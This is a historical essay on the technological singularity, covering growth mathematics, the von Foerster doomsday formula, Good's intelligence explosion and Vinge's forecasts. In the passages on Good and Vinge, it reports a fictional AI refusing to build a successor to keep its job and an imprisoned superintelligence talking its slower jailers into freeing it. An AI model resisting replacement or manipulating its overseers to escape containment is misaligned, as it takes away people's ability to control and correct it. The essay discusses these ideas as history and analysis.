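# The technological singularity: the history of the idea and the scenarios it covers

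## What the word "singularity" means

The technological singularity, or "the singularity", is a hypothetical turning point at which technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), changes human life so fast or so deeply that past experience is no longer a guide to the future. The word covers several predictions. Accelerating change is the claim that technological progress feeds on itself and so speeds up along a regular curve. The event horizon is the claim that nobody can predict the future once smarter-than-human minds exist. The intelligence explosion is the claim that minds able to design better minds start a feedback loop that ends in intelligence far above the human level. People have argued over these ideas since the 1950s and still do as of December 2026.

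Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, separated these three meanings in a 2007 post for what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, listed nine meanings and identified the same three as the major groupings. One can happen without another. Technology might keep accelerating for another century without any machine designing a better machine. A single mind much smarter than ours might make the future unpredictable even if it never improved itself. And a feedback loop in AI design could start while most other technologies were not advancing.

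The word is still ambiguous. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, said that the singularity had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival company Anthropic, lectured to the International Monetary Fund on the subject. Clark wrote in *Import AI 477* (2026) that "we're in the early stages of the singularity". By December Altman was placing humanity "on the eve of the singularity", according to Sanders's *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near* (2026). Altman may have changed his position since July, or the meaning of the word may have changed. It is hard to tell which because, as Sanders notes, the singularity has no agreed measurable threshold.

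Some related terms are easier to define. A superintelligence is a mind far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. The philosopher David Chalmers sets a very high bar in *The Singularity* (2010), where a superintelligence is at least as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse. Recursive self-improvement means AI improving AI, with each version helping to build the next. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, applies the term even where humans still do almost all the work and even where the gains soon die out, so recursive self-improvement in this sense need not lead to an explosion.

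Moore's law, named after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. In *The Singularity May Never Be Near*, Walsh (2016) judged it reasonably accurate from 1975 onwards. It describes a trend in the chip industry, and no law of nature requires that trend to continue.

### The mathematical point and the black hole

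In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a formula stops giving finite values or is otherwise no longer well-behaved. A simple example is 1/x, which has a singularity at x = 0. At x = 0.1 the formula gives 10, and at x = 0.001 it gives 1,000. It exceeds any number, however large, when x is positive and close enough to zero. At x = 0 it has no value.

Applied to history, this picture implies a date. Some measure of technology grows along a curve that reaches infinity at a particular moment, which anyone with the formula can calculate in advance. But it doesn't usefully describe what comes afterwards. The formula 1/(1 − t), for example, gives negative numbers once t is greater than 1, and a population or a computing speed can't be negative.

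Physicists borrowed the word for places where their description of space and time breaks down. A black hole is a region whose gravity lets nothing escape, not even light. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Singularities and Black Holes* (2009), the path of an object that falls into one ends at the central singularity after a finite time, and the usual measures of space-time curvature grow without bound as the object approaches it. Some physicists accept the singularity as a real feature of the world. Many others conclude that general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, is no longer accurate there, just as scientists in most fields treat an infinity in their equations as a sign that the theory has failed. If the technological singularity resembles a black hole's in this second sense, the word describes a failure of our models at some future point and leaves open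 what will happen there.

The event horizon surrounds the centre of the black hole at some distance and is the surface from which nothing can return. An observer outside receives no signal from beyond it. This feature matters for the claim about unpredictability, which the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge expressed through the black hole. The inventor Ray Kurzweil accepts the comparison but draws a milder lesson from it. In the *Epilogue* to *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he points out that physicists have reached conclusions about black holes by reasoning, without entering one, and argues that people can think usefully about a future they cannot see.

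The physics differs from the popular image. A person who falls through an event horizon notices nothing unusual there, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, and no local measurement could locate it. By analogy, people might live through a historical event horizon without being able to say when it happened. Nothing becomes infinite at the horizon either. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, contained an infinity there, but physicists eventually established that it came from the choice of coordinates. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses this case as a warning about measurement. The prediction that the future is unforeseeable therefore uses the image of the horizon but is named after the singularity at the centre, which is a separate thing.

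### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Whether a forecast contains a singularity in the mathematician's sense depends on the kind of growth it assumes. Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every equal stretch of time, so the quantity stays finite at every date. Something that doubles every two years, as transistor counts do under Moore's law, is 32 times larger after 10 years, 1,024 times larger after 20, and about a thousand trillion times larger after a century.

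Exponential growth can still take people by surprise. In the book's opening chapter, *The Six Epochs*, Kurzweil gives the example of a lake where lily pads double every few days. The owner leaves on holiday when they cover less than 1% of the water, but seven doublings multiply the pads by 128, which is enough to cover the lake. The pads keep doubling at the same rate throughout. On a scale where each step up the page means ten times more, their growth is a straight line and no date stands out.

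This is why some mathematically minded readers dislike the word. Walsh objects that many proponents of a singularity argue only for exponential growth, which has no singularity. The Foresight Institute's *Singularity, part 2* argues that even if the whole Earth suddenly turned into uranium-235, a simple exponential could describe the explosion. Kurzweil concedes in *The Six Epochs* that the growth rates stay finite, though so extreme that they "appear to rupture the fabric of human history".

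Hyperbolic growth, in which the percentage growth rate rises as the quantity gets larger, does contain a singularity. For example, the equation dx/dt = x² sets the speed of growth equal to the square of the current size. If x starts at 1, its reciprocal, 1/x, falls by one per unit of time. At time t the reciprocal equals 1 − t, so x equals 1/(1 − t). As t approaches 1, the reciprocal approaches zero and x goes to infinity. The table compares this with an exponential that starts at the same size and growth rate.

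| Time t | Hyperbolic: 1/(1 − t) | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 1.65 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 2.46 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 2.69 |
| 1 | infinite | 2.72 |

The exponential takes the same time for every doubling, while the hyperbola takes 0.5 units of time for the first, 0.25 for the second, 0.125 for the third, and so on, so that infinitely many doublings take exactly 1 unit in total. Chalmers describes a speed explosion, a runaway increase in how fast minds think, with the same pattern. If designers need two years of their own working time to double the speed of processors, and are themselves programs running on those processors, the first doubling takes two calendar years, the second one year and the third six months, and the series reaches its limit after four years.

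A small change in one exponent can turn exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity at a finite date. Economists often write the growth rule as dA/dt = kAʳ, where A is the level of technology or ability and k is a constant. Growth is exponential when r equals 1 and slower when r is below 1. When r is above 1, A reaches infinity at a finite date, however small the excess, as Johansen and Sornette (2001) stress in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*. If A and k both start at 1, A reaches infinity at time 1 when r is 2, at time 10 when r is 1.1 and at time 100 when r is 1.01. Nobody can measure such an exponent for intelligence nearly that precisely.

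Recursive self-improvement is one mechanism that might turn exponential growth into growth that reaches infinity in a finite time. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, works through a toy case. Human engineers start out 100 times more intelligent than the AI they are building, and the AI's intelligence doubles every 18 months. Because the engineers' intelligence stays constant, the AI's growth is exponential, and it catches up with them in about ten years. The AI then takes over the engineering, so its growth rate rises with its own intelligence. The equation becomes dA/dt = kA², and its solution reaches infinity a little over two years later.

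Those dates are only an illustration, and they rest on the assumption that an engineer twice as intelligent makes AI improve twice as fast. Kendiukhov also tries a weaker link, in which the growth rate rises only with the logarithm of the engineer's intelligence. The singularity then disappears, though growth is still faster than exponential. For example, a quantity that starts at 2 and squares itself every year grows to 4, 16, 256 and then 65,536. It doubles once in the first year, twice in the second, four times in the third and eight times in the fourth, so the doubling time keeps shrinking. But each squaring still takes a full year, so the quantity is finite at every date. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* makes a related point about data: monthly growth of 10%, then 20%, then 30% would be startling, but would not by itself show that a singularity lay ahead.

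### Why the curve has to break

No physical quantity can follow a hyperbola to its end, partly because the doublings eventually have to happen too fast. If the time unit in the table above is a century, x passes a billion about three seconds before the end and has to double again within the next second and a half. No population or economy can do that. Neither can AI research, however clever the researchers, because designing, building and testing a better system always takes some time. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that if each round of improvement has a minimum duration, growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date, no matter how large the gain in each round.

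Matter and energy are limited too, so even exponential growth can't continue forever. Kurzweil's *Epilogue* puts the peak potential of a one-kilogram computer at about 10⁴² calculations per second, and the low end of the range for a human brain at 10¹⁶. A one-kilogram machine that started at 10¹⁶ and doubled its speed every two years would reach that peak in roughly 170 years. Expanding into space would provide more resources, but nothing travels faster than light. Sandberg notes that the reachable volume therefore grows at most with the cube of time, which any exponential eventually exceeds.

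Some measures can become infinite even when nothing strange happens to the thing being measured. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* gives the average time between a machine's failures as an example. If the machine stops failing, that average becomes infinite, but its success rate only reaches 100%. The infinity comes from the choice of measure, like the one at the event horizon, which physicists removed by changing coordinates.

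When a hyperbola fitted to real data gives a date for the singularity, the quantity cannot actually become infinite on that date. Johansen and Sornette fitted such a curve to estimates of world population from the year 0 to 1998, and it ran to infinity in about 2078. They call an infinite population "clearly impossible on a finite Earth" and read the result as a sign of a coming change of regime. The date was imprecise, since curves ending in 2030, 2040 and 2050 all captured the later acceleration, and a fuller analysis that included economic data gave 2052, plus or minus ten years. The break had already begun by the time of their analysis, since the population's growth rate had peaked in 1970, some 80 years before 2052. A fitted singularity can show at most that the pattern must fail before the date, if it has not failed already. It cannot show whether growth will then level off, continue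 more slowly or collapse.

An intelligence explosion could still happen even if nothing becomes infinite. Sandberg complains that the name "singularity" has led people to reject the idea on those grounds, when few if any writers find literally infinite progress plausible. A hyperbola can describe a process well for a while and then stop fitting, just as an exponential describes the growth of bacteria in a dish until the food runs out. Chalmers thinks the physical limits are real but probably far above the human brain. Machines that improved themselves to a thousand times human ability and then stalled would far surpass human intelligence without producing a mathematical singularity.

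## Von Neumann, von Foerster and Good, 1955 to 1965

In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler argued in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter to a New Zealand newspaper, that machines were developing far faster than plants or animals and that people were creating their own successors. He added that machinery was already helping to make machinery. The computing pioneer Alan Turing (1951) described in *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, a talk for BBC radio, how a fairly simple machine could learn from experience to cope with a much wider range of situations. He thought that such machines would soon outstrip human powers and would probably take control at some stage, as in Butler's novel *Erewhon*. Neither writer described a cycle in which each machine designs a better one.

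### Ulam's memoir of von Neumann

The best-known early use of "singularity" for a turning point in history comes from an obituary of John von Neumann, a Hungarian-born mathematician who helped to develop the electronic computer and died in February 1957. In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Stanislaw Ulam (1958), a friend of 25 years, recalled a conversation with him about the accelerating progress of technology and the changes in how people live. These seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue in their familiar form.

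Ulam's account of the conversation consists of that single sentence. He doesn't date the conversation or say which of the two men used the word "singularity", and the phrasing may well be his own. In a letter to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, Ulam (1957) apologised for having rushed the first version of the text to meet a deadline.

The sentence concerns technology in general and does not mention computers or thinking machines. It combines accelerating change with a hint of the event horizon, since life as people know it ends at the singularity, but Ulam does not claim that what comes next is unpredictable. Some later writers have read the modern meaning back into it. *The Advent of Technological Singularity* (Lara, Lizcano and colleagues, 2019), for example, defines the singularity as AI that surpasses human intelligence, and then credits von Neumann with first using the term in a technological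 context.

"Essential singularity" is also a technical term, which both men would have known. A function behaves much more erratically near an essential singularity than 1/x does near zero. The function e^(1/x) goes to infinity as x approaches zero from above and to zero as x approaches from below. If x can be a complex number, the function takes every value except zero infinitely often, however close to zero one looks. In this strict sense, history would not be heading towards any particular state, not even an infinite one. Ulam may simply have liked the phrase, but on the next page he writes that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", which in mathematics means extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. A function cannot be extended in this way to an essential singularity.

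Von Neumann did think about machines that make better machines, in separate work on the theory of automata. In lectures from the late 1940s, he said that simple automata can only build things simpler than themselves, but that above some level of complexity the process "can become explosive", with each automaton producing more capable ones. Muehlhauser (2012) quotes the passage in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, a timeline of early ideas. The passage comes close to describing an intelligence explosion, but Ulam does not connect it with the conversation about history.

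### Technology on a finite Earth

*Can we survive technology?* (von Neumann, 1955) is a better guide to what von Neumann had in mind. Fortune magazine had asked prominent Americans what the country would be like in 1980, and most of the answers were cheerful, according to The Free Press. Von Neumann instead described a crisis that was already under way because technology was running out of room.

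The essay argues that from the mid-eighteenth century to the early twentieth, industrial societies could relieve the tensions that technology caused by expanding into new territory and forming larger political units. People mostly used faster machines and communications to do larger things in the same time, rather than the same things in less time, because human reaction times and habits still set the pace. Organisations, economies and states grew as a result, but the size of the Earth limits how far they can grow.

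The limit appeared first in war, and by 1940 even the larger countries of western continental Europe were too small to be adequate military units. Von Neumann feared that, with nuclear weapons, a minor invention might decide a war before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. He thought the crisis would probably develop far beyond all earlier patterns by 1980, and that nobody could say when or how it would end. This is close to what Ulam reports, in that technology accelerates, existing arrangements fail, and the outcome is unknown. But in the essay the cause is the finite size of the planet, and computers appear only as tools for calculation, industrial control and planning.

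The essay also says that carbon dioxide from coal and oil, more than half of it released during the previous generation, might already have warmed the world by about one degree Fahrenheit (a little over half a degree Celsius). Modern temperature records show less warming than that for the mid-1950s. The stevereads blog post *The sixtieth anniversary (at least) of our knowledge of global warming* (2015) reprints the sentence to show how old the idea is. Von Neumann treated the climate and accelerating technology as parts of the same problem, but half a century later people would argue over whether warming or the singularity deserved attention first.

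Ulam remembered most of von Neumann's guesses about the Second World War as "amazingly correct". After the war, however, von Neumann thought another calamity was extremely likely almost immediately, and it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had too much faith in rational explanations of events, possibly a habit from game theory. The nuclear war that the essay treats as a serious possibility had also not happened by 1980, though the two superpowers still had the weapons to fight one.

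### The doomsday formula

Five years after von Neumann's essay, which contains no formula for the acceleration, *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave one for world population in the journal *Science*. According to the formula, the population would become infinite on Friday, 13 November 2026, if it kept growing as it had for the previous two thousand years. Heinz von Foerster was an Austrian-born physicist, and he, Mora and Amiot all worked in the electrical engineering department of the University of Illinois.

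Biologists usually assume that crowding slows a population's growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so growth per fly falls as the flies multiply, and eventually their number levels off. Von Foerster and colleagues assumed the opposite for humans. People can communicate and form coalitions, and a larger coalition may be better at overcoming the hazards of nature, in which case the growth rate per person rises with the number of people.

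The growth rate per person is a₀N^(1/k), where N is the population and a₀ and k are constants. The total growth is this rate times N, so dN/dt = a₀N^(1 + 1/k). The exponent is greater than 1 for any positive k, so the growth is hyperbolic.

To find the constants, the three researchers collected 24 estimates of world population, ranging from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted the curve by least squares. The result was

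N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where t is the year. The curve missed the estimates by about 7%, measured as a root mean square. Since k came out at 0.99, the growth rule is almost exactly dN/dt proportional to N², and each doubling takes about half of the time that is left.

In 1960 there were 66.87 years left. Raising this to the power 0.99 gives 64.1, and dividing 179 billion by 64.1 gives 2.8 billion people, a little below the actual 3.0 billion. In 2020 there were 6.87 years left, and the formula gives almost 27 billion people. The actual figure was about 7.8 billion.

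| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1994 | 5.6 | 5.7 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.8 |

For more than thirty years after publication, there were slightly more people than the formula predicted. The mathematician Brad Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that population was still ahead of schedule in 1994, halfway between the paper's publication and the date it predicted. The formula required annual growth to rise from 1.5% in 1960 to 2.1% in 1980, 3.0% in 1994 and 14% in 2020. Actual growth exceeded this during the 1960s, peaked at about 2.1% towards the end of that decade, and then fell to about 1.5% by the mid-1990s and 1% by 2020. The lead built up in the early years kept population above the prediction for about two decades after growth began to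 slow, so the 1994 total alone still seemed to support the formula.

The immediate reason for the break was that people had fewer children. Women had about five children each on average in the early 1960s and have a little over two now. The coalition argument doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that a society better at keeping people alive will have a larger population as a result. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, describes the failure as a broken feedback loop. More people had led to more inventions, which allowed the world to support more people, until population stopped responding. Alexander suggests that AI might restart the loop, because money could then buy more researchers without more people being born.

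When the date arrived last month, the world had about 8.3 billion people, and its population was growing by less than 1% a year. The formula gives about 62 trillion for the day before, which would have left each person roughly two square metres of land. Von Foerster and colleagues had written that their great-great-grandchildren would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve, because technology had always managed to feed people.

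It is hard to say how seriously they meant this. UIAA's *Ingenious* (2020), an article from the University of Illinois alumni association, calls the formula "tongue-in-cheek" and notes that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday. The fitted date was uncertain by 5.5 years in either direction, so the exact day was clearly a joke. Newspapers and magazines covered it anyway. Two weeks after the paper appeared, Science News ran the headline *Humanity to Annihilate Itself on Nov. 13, 2026* (1960).

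The forecast was also conditional, and the three researchers wanted people to make it false, so in that sense its failure does not count against them. They proposed a "peoplo-stat", a form of social control to hold the population constant by cutting the average family to just above two children. Families have since shrunk to about that size, though in most countries no authority set a target.

Their confidence in the date is harder to defend. They calculated that Charlemagne, using the evidence available around 800, could have predicted doomsday to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. By 1960 the forecast needed to extend the data by only 4% in time. But on a hyperbola, all the remaining growth, including infinitely many doublings, takes place in that final stretch, so two thousand years of a good fit provided little evidence about it. The formula also fails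 for the distant past. They acknowledged that it puts the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before any estimate of the beginning of the universe.

### Good's intelligence explosion

The British statistician I. J. Good, who had worked with Turing on breaking German codes during the Second World War, described a feedback loop that does not depend on the number of people. In his argument, machines take over the design of machines, so human designers no longer set the pace of that work, whereas in von Neumann's essay human reactions set the pace of most activities.

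In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, a lecture at IBM, Good (1959) said that a sufficiently good machine could design an even better one and that an "explosion" would follow, ending in either utopia or human extermination. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, Good (1962) sketched a route to such a machine. Engineers would first build something with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. At many times the expense, they could probably reach the level of a human baby, and for a small percentage more, that of the baby Newton. They would then educate the machine, teach it how it was built, and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good used "explosive" to mean progress far faster than any science had ever seen.

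The version that later writers quote is from Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. It takes only a few lines:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of these intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
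4. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, which would leave human intelligence far behind.

Good concludes that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

By definition, the machine surpasses every human at every intellectual task, including engineering, so step 3 looks reasonable as long as a better design exists. A machine that was better than people at designing AI would be enough to start the loop, even if it was ordinary at poetry and chess.

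Step 4 of Good's argument needs a premise that he leaves out, which is that each improvement makes the next one easy enough to keep the process going. Without it, the argument is not quite the "simple and elegant proof" described by James Barrat, whose account of Good appeared on Gizmodo. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor that is 10% better, that the successor manages a further 5%, the next machine 2.5%, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as step 3 requires, but the total improvement never exceeds about 21%. If every improvement were 10%, fifty of them would multiply the original ability by 117. Good's first three steps are compatible with either series, and they don't settle how long each improvement takes.

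Good offers some reasons to expect large gains, but they concern the cost of the first machine. B. V. Bowden, an opponent, had said on television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains in the usual way. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably build an ultraintelligent one for twice the price. His remark about the baby Newton relies on a similar intuition, that the step from ordinary ability to genius is small compared with the step from nothing to ordinary ability. This may be right, but it is little evidence that the tenth or hundredth redesign would bring large gains.

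Good is more open in the 1962 chapter about what might go wrong. He mentions that a brain with too many neurons, real or artificial, might be impossible to organise, just as a business or a country can be too large. Machine intelligence might also have a "ceiling", leaving computers useful for retrieving information and translating languages but uninspired by the standards of gifted people, though Good thought the odds were against this. The book's editor inserted a further objection, that even a very good artificial intelligence might take a long time to solve some scientific problems, especially if the best clues came from experiences that people could not translate into machine language.

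Good also considered whether a machine would agree to design a better one. In one science fiction story, a machine refuses because it does not want to lose its job. Good answered that the machine could instead improve itself by acquiring new equipment, until it was unrecognizable. Much later, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky started from Good's paragraph and addressed the missing premise by asking how quickly intelligence grows when a mind keeps using it to make itself more intelligent.

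The proviso about docility is also incomplete, because the 1965 paper gives no method for making the machine docile. People are supposed to learn from the machine how to control it, but they can rely on its advice only if it is already docile. The IBM lecture had at least stated the aim of giving machines the goal of serving human beings. In 1962 Good proposed that there should eventually be only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations. If America and Russia each built one, he suggested, the two machines would presumably agree to connect themselves.

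Good's 1965 paper opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. Good then cites an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least £100 billion to the world, and values the machine at a "megakeynes", or a million times as much, "although the sign is uncertain". The machine might give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely, or it might make humanity redundant.

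In 1962 Good guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would arrive in 1978. By 1965 he would say only that one was more likely than not within the twentieth century. No such machine had been built by either date. Another forecast was that large computers would surely reach a billion pulses per second by 1980, a speed that ordinary processors reached only around 2000.

Good was much better at guessing what kind of machine it would be. In the paper, he expected a very large artificial neural network with many parts working in parallel, which would learn from positive and negative reinforcement and handle ordinary language very easily. It would learn the meanings of words from experience, so nobody would have to solve all the problems of semantics first. Apart from the tiny radio transmitters he imagined connecting the artificial neurons, this is a fair description of the leading AI systems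 of 2026.

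## Vinge and the unpredictable future, 1983 to 2000

Vernor Vinge, who taught mathematics and computer science at San Diego State University, came to the idea of the singularity by trying to write science fiction. His story "Bookworm, Run!" (1966) is about a chimpanzee whose brain has a direct link to computer databases. As Vinge later told it, he proposed a sequel about a human with the same link, and the editor John W. Campbell replied that neither he nor anyone else could write it. A character far more intelligent than the author has to come up with plans that the author can't think of.

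Writers of "hard" science fiction, who try to work out what technology would allow, soon had the same problem with whole settings. If technology is about to produce minds greater than ours, those minds will shape every later century in which a story might be set, and the writer has little idea what they will do.

In a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*, Vinge recalled first using the term "technological singularity" on a scientific panel in 1982. He published the idea in the January 1983 issue of the magazine Omni. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that nobody could see past that point any better than into "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He argued that this made realistic extrapolation to an interstellar future impossible, and that an author who wanted to set a story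 more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to slow progress enough for the world to stay intelligible.

This argument assumes only that some kind of mind well beyond ours will exist. Good's feedback loop, in which machines design better machines, would speed up the change, but Vinge argues in the Omni article that the future becomes unpredictable to us as soon as greater minds exist. The label "event horizon" for this prediction came later.

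In two novels, Vinge found other ways around the problem, without describing the singularity from the inside. In *Marooned in Realtime* (1986), the characters spend the crucial years in suspended time and emerge to find that the rest of humanity has vanished. In *A Fire Upon the Deep* (1992), the laws of nature vary across the galaxy, and superhuman minds can exist only in its outer regions.

### The 1993 paper

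Ten years after the Omni article, Vinge turned the writer's problem into a dated forecast. Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, told a NASA symposium that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence", and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He saw four routes:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
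- Large computer networks, together with their users, might wake up as a superhuman mind.
- The connection between people and computers might become so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the human intellect.

Vinge took the number of routes as a further reason for confidence, since only one has to succeed. But all except the biological one rely heavily on better computer hardware, so they are not fully independent. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out to him that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for thirty years, so Vinge specified that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady progress of computer hardware.

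Experts disagreed widely about how far computer hardware was from matching the human brain. Vinge reports that at a workshop in August 1992, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of a thousand. Others suspected that a single neuron does much more computing than generally believed, so the gap might be a factor of ten billion. If computers double in power every two years, the smaller gap would close in 20 years and the larger in 66. Vinge thought that with the larger gap the singularity might never come. In that case, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work, and the very powerful machines that resulted would never become aware.

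Vinge expected superhuman minds, if they arrived, to speed up progress, and he drew an analogy with evolution. Animals often adapt no faster than natural selection, which tests a variation by letting creatures live or die. People can run such tests in their heads, which lets them solve many problems thousands of times faster. Minds that ran these simulations at much higher speeds would be as far from us as we are from other animals, and they could create still more intelligent minds in less time. Vinge considered greater-than-human intelligence the essence of the singularity. He thought von Neumann had been talking about normal progress, which on its own would bring only "a glut of technical riches".

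Vinge also argued that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government understands and fears the danger. Each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a country that forbids the next step merely ensures that somebody else takes it first.

This is a good argument about small steps that bring immediate benefits and are easy to hide. It is weaker where the work is conspicuous, because rivals who can check on each other have less reason to fear being overtaken in secret. The leading AI systems of 2026 need enormous data centres, which Vinge did not foresee in the paper. He also assumes that competitors will still want the advantage even when they believe the last step will end the human era. Some might, particularly if each expects the others to go ahead anyway, but this political claim needs more support than he gives it.

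Vinge thought competition would also work against safety measures, such as building rules of conduct into the machine. He expected any rules strict enough to be effective to make the machine less capable than an unrestricted model, so buyers and armies would favour the unrestricted one.

Another is to lock the machine up and use only its answers. Vinge asks the reader to imagine being the prisoner, with jailers who think a million times more slowly. For each second the jailers have to think, the prisoner has more than eleven days. Vinge had little doubt that over some years of the prisoner's time, the prisoner could offer "helpful advice" that would also lead to freedom.

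Vinge used the term "weak superhumanity" for a mind that has human abilities but runs faster. Strong superhumanity would be a difference in quality. For example, he thought a dog's mind running at very high speed would probably not reach any human insight, even after the equivalent of a thousand years. He complained that most speculation was only about the faster kind of mind.

### Amplifying human intelligence

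Of the four routes, Vinge most wanted to draw attention to the ones that start from people. He called this approach intelligence amplification and thought it "a much easier road" to superhuman intelligence than pure AI. He reasoned that evolution had already solved the hardest problems in building a human mind, so improving one ought to be easier than working out what a mind is and then building one from nothing. He believed that even in 1993 a person with a PhD and a good computer could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test.

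His suggested projects were mostly modest. They included human-computer teams at chess tournaments, software to help groups work together, portable access to networks, and direct links between nerves and electronics. Even a link carrying 100 bits per second would greatly help people paralysed by a stroke. He thought the internet was moving fastest and might reach the singularity first.

Vinge admits in the paper that he had hoped to find amplifying human intelligence clearly safer than building a mind from scratch, but did not. A reviewer had pointed out that amplifying individuals would create "a rather sinister elite". Millions of years of evolution have also led people to treat competition as deadly, and a mind built from scratch might be kinder. Vinge recommended amplification because it looked easier and gave people more options, without reaching a firm view on its safety.

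Vinge seems to have been wrong about which route to superhuman intelligence was easier. Computers have come much closer to it than brain implants or genetic changes have, although today's leading AI systems learned largely from text that people had written and put online. Chess is a small example of what can happen to a team made up of a human and a computer. In 1998 Garry Kasparov, then the world's top-rated player, played a match in which each side used a computer, and for some years a human with a program could beat a program alone. Programs have since become so strong that the human adds little or nothing.

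### Can anyone predict a smarter mind?

Vinge varied in how strongly he claimed that the future was unpredictable. Recalling the 1982 panel, he said that the future would be "in some sense unknowable", because the creative impetus would no longer come from people. In a 1995 Wired article, he said that things are "completely unknowable beyond that point".

If a club chess player could predict the world champion's move in every position, the club player could play those moves and be as good as the champion. So a weaker player can't, in general, predict a champion's moves, and the same reasoning applies to a mind that is better than ours at science or strategy. This part of Vinge's argument seems right.

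Yet anyone can predict that the champion will win, without foreseeing a single move, because we know the champion is trying to win and is very good at it. The best chess programs have been beyond every human player for about twenty years. Nobody can say in advance what moves they will play against a grandmaster, but we can confidently expect them to win. So "completely unknowable" is too strong, because an outcome can be much easier to predict than the steps that lead to it.

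Chess is an easy case, however, because the rules are fixed, there are only three possible results, and everyone knows the champion wants to win. With a superhuman mind we might not know the goal, and then we can say only that the world will probably end up closer to that goal. If its goals leave no room for people, we can still predict that people will lose, as the club player does, without knowing how. If several such minds want different things, the prediction is weaker still.

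In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter takes the difficulty of understanding superhuman minds further than Vinge does. He notes that perfectly compressed information looks exactly like random noise, so a society that stored and sent everything efficiently might look like noise to outside observers. Physical limits would still apply to such a society, and Hutter adds that observers could measure some of its coarse statistical or thermodynamic properties. For example, they might know how much energy it used without knowing what it was doing.

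Vinge himself relies on some foresight in his paper. He argues that people can't prevent the singularity but are free to "establish initial conditions" that make it less harmful, which makes sense only if different beginnings lead to foreseeably different results. He also describes minds that can merge, copy parts of themselves and share thoughts much faster than speech allows. He considers both human extinction and a world in which human-level minds survive as components of larger ones, some of them only processing signals. At a talk in 2007 he suggested that mature machine minds would keep people as a backup. According to the Long Now Foundation (2007), which hosted the talk, someone asked how long the machines would be clever enough to exterminate us but not yet wise enough to keep us. Vinge answered "about four hours," presumably as a joke.

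The most defensible version of Vinge's claim is that we will be unable to predict the details of the future, and that forecasts of the outcome will be only as good as our knowledge of what the new minds want. This limit is still serious enough to leave a novelist with almost no plot, though governments may have something to plan for.

### The forecast after thirty years

In another talk for the Long Now Foundation (2004), the novelist Bruce Sterling made fun of the idea. Sterling observed that the world was still intelligible and said the singularity now felt like something from the dot-com bubble, with "no business model". It was too early to test Vinge's prediction, since Vinge had said he would be surprised if the singularity arrived before 2005.

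Vinge (2010) kept to the same dates in a talk at an AI conference. He didn't think anyone had learned more about what would follow the singularity. He dropped biology from his list of routes and added "digital Gaia", in which tiny networked sensors and processors spread through everything people make. He also said the next few years would be "profoundly interesting" for self-driving cars and machine translation, and neural networks did transform both fields over the following decade.

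The thirty years ended in March 2023, the month OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model that did well in many professional exams but still made elementary mistakes. Nobody had created a greater-than-human intelligence and the human era had not ended, so the forecast, read plainly, was wrong. In his opening sentence, Vinge predicted only the "technological means", and a defender might argue that the hardware and basic methods existed by 2023. But nobody can check this until someone builds the machine, and later in the paper Vinge says he expects it to be created within the thirty years.

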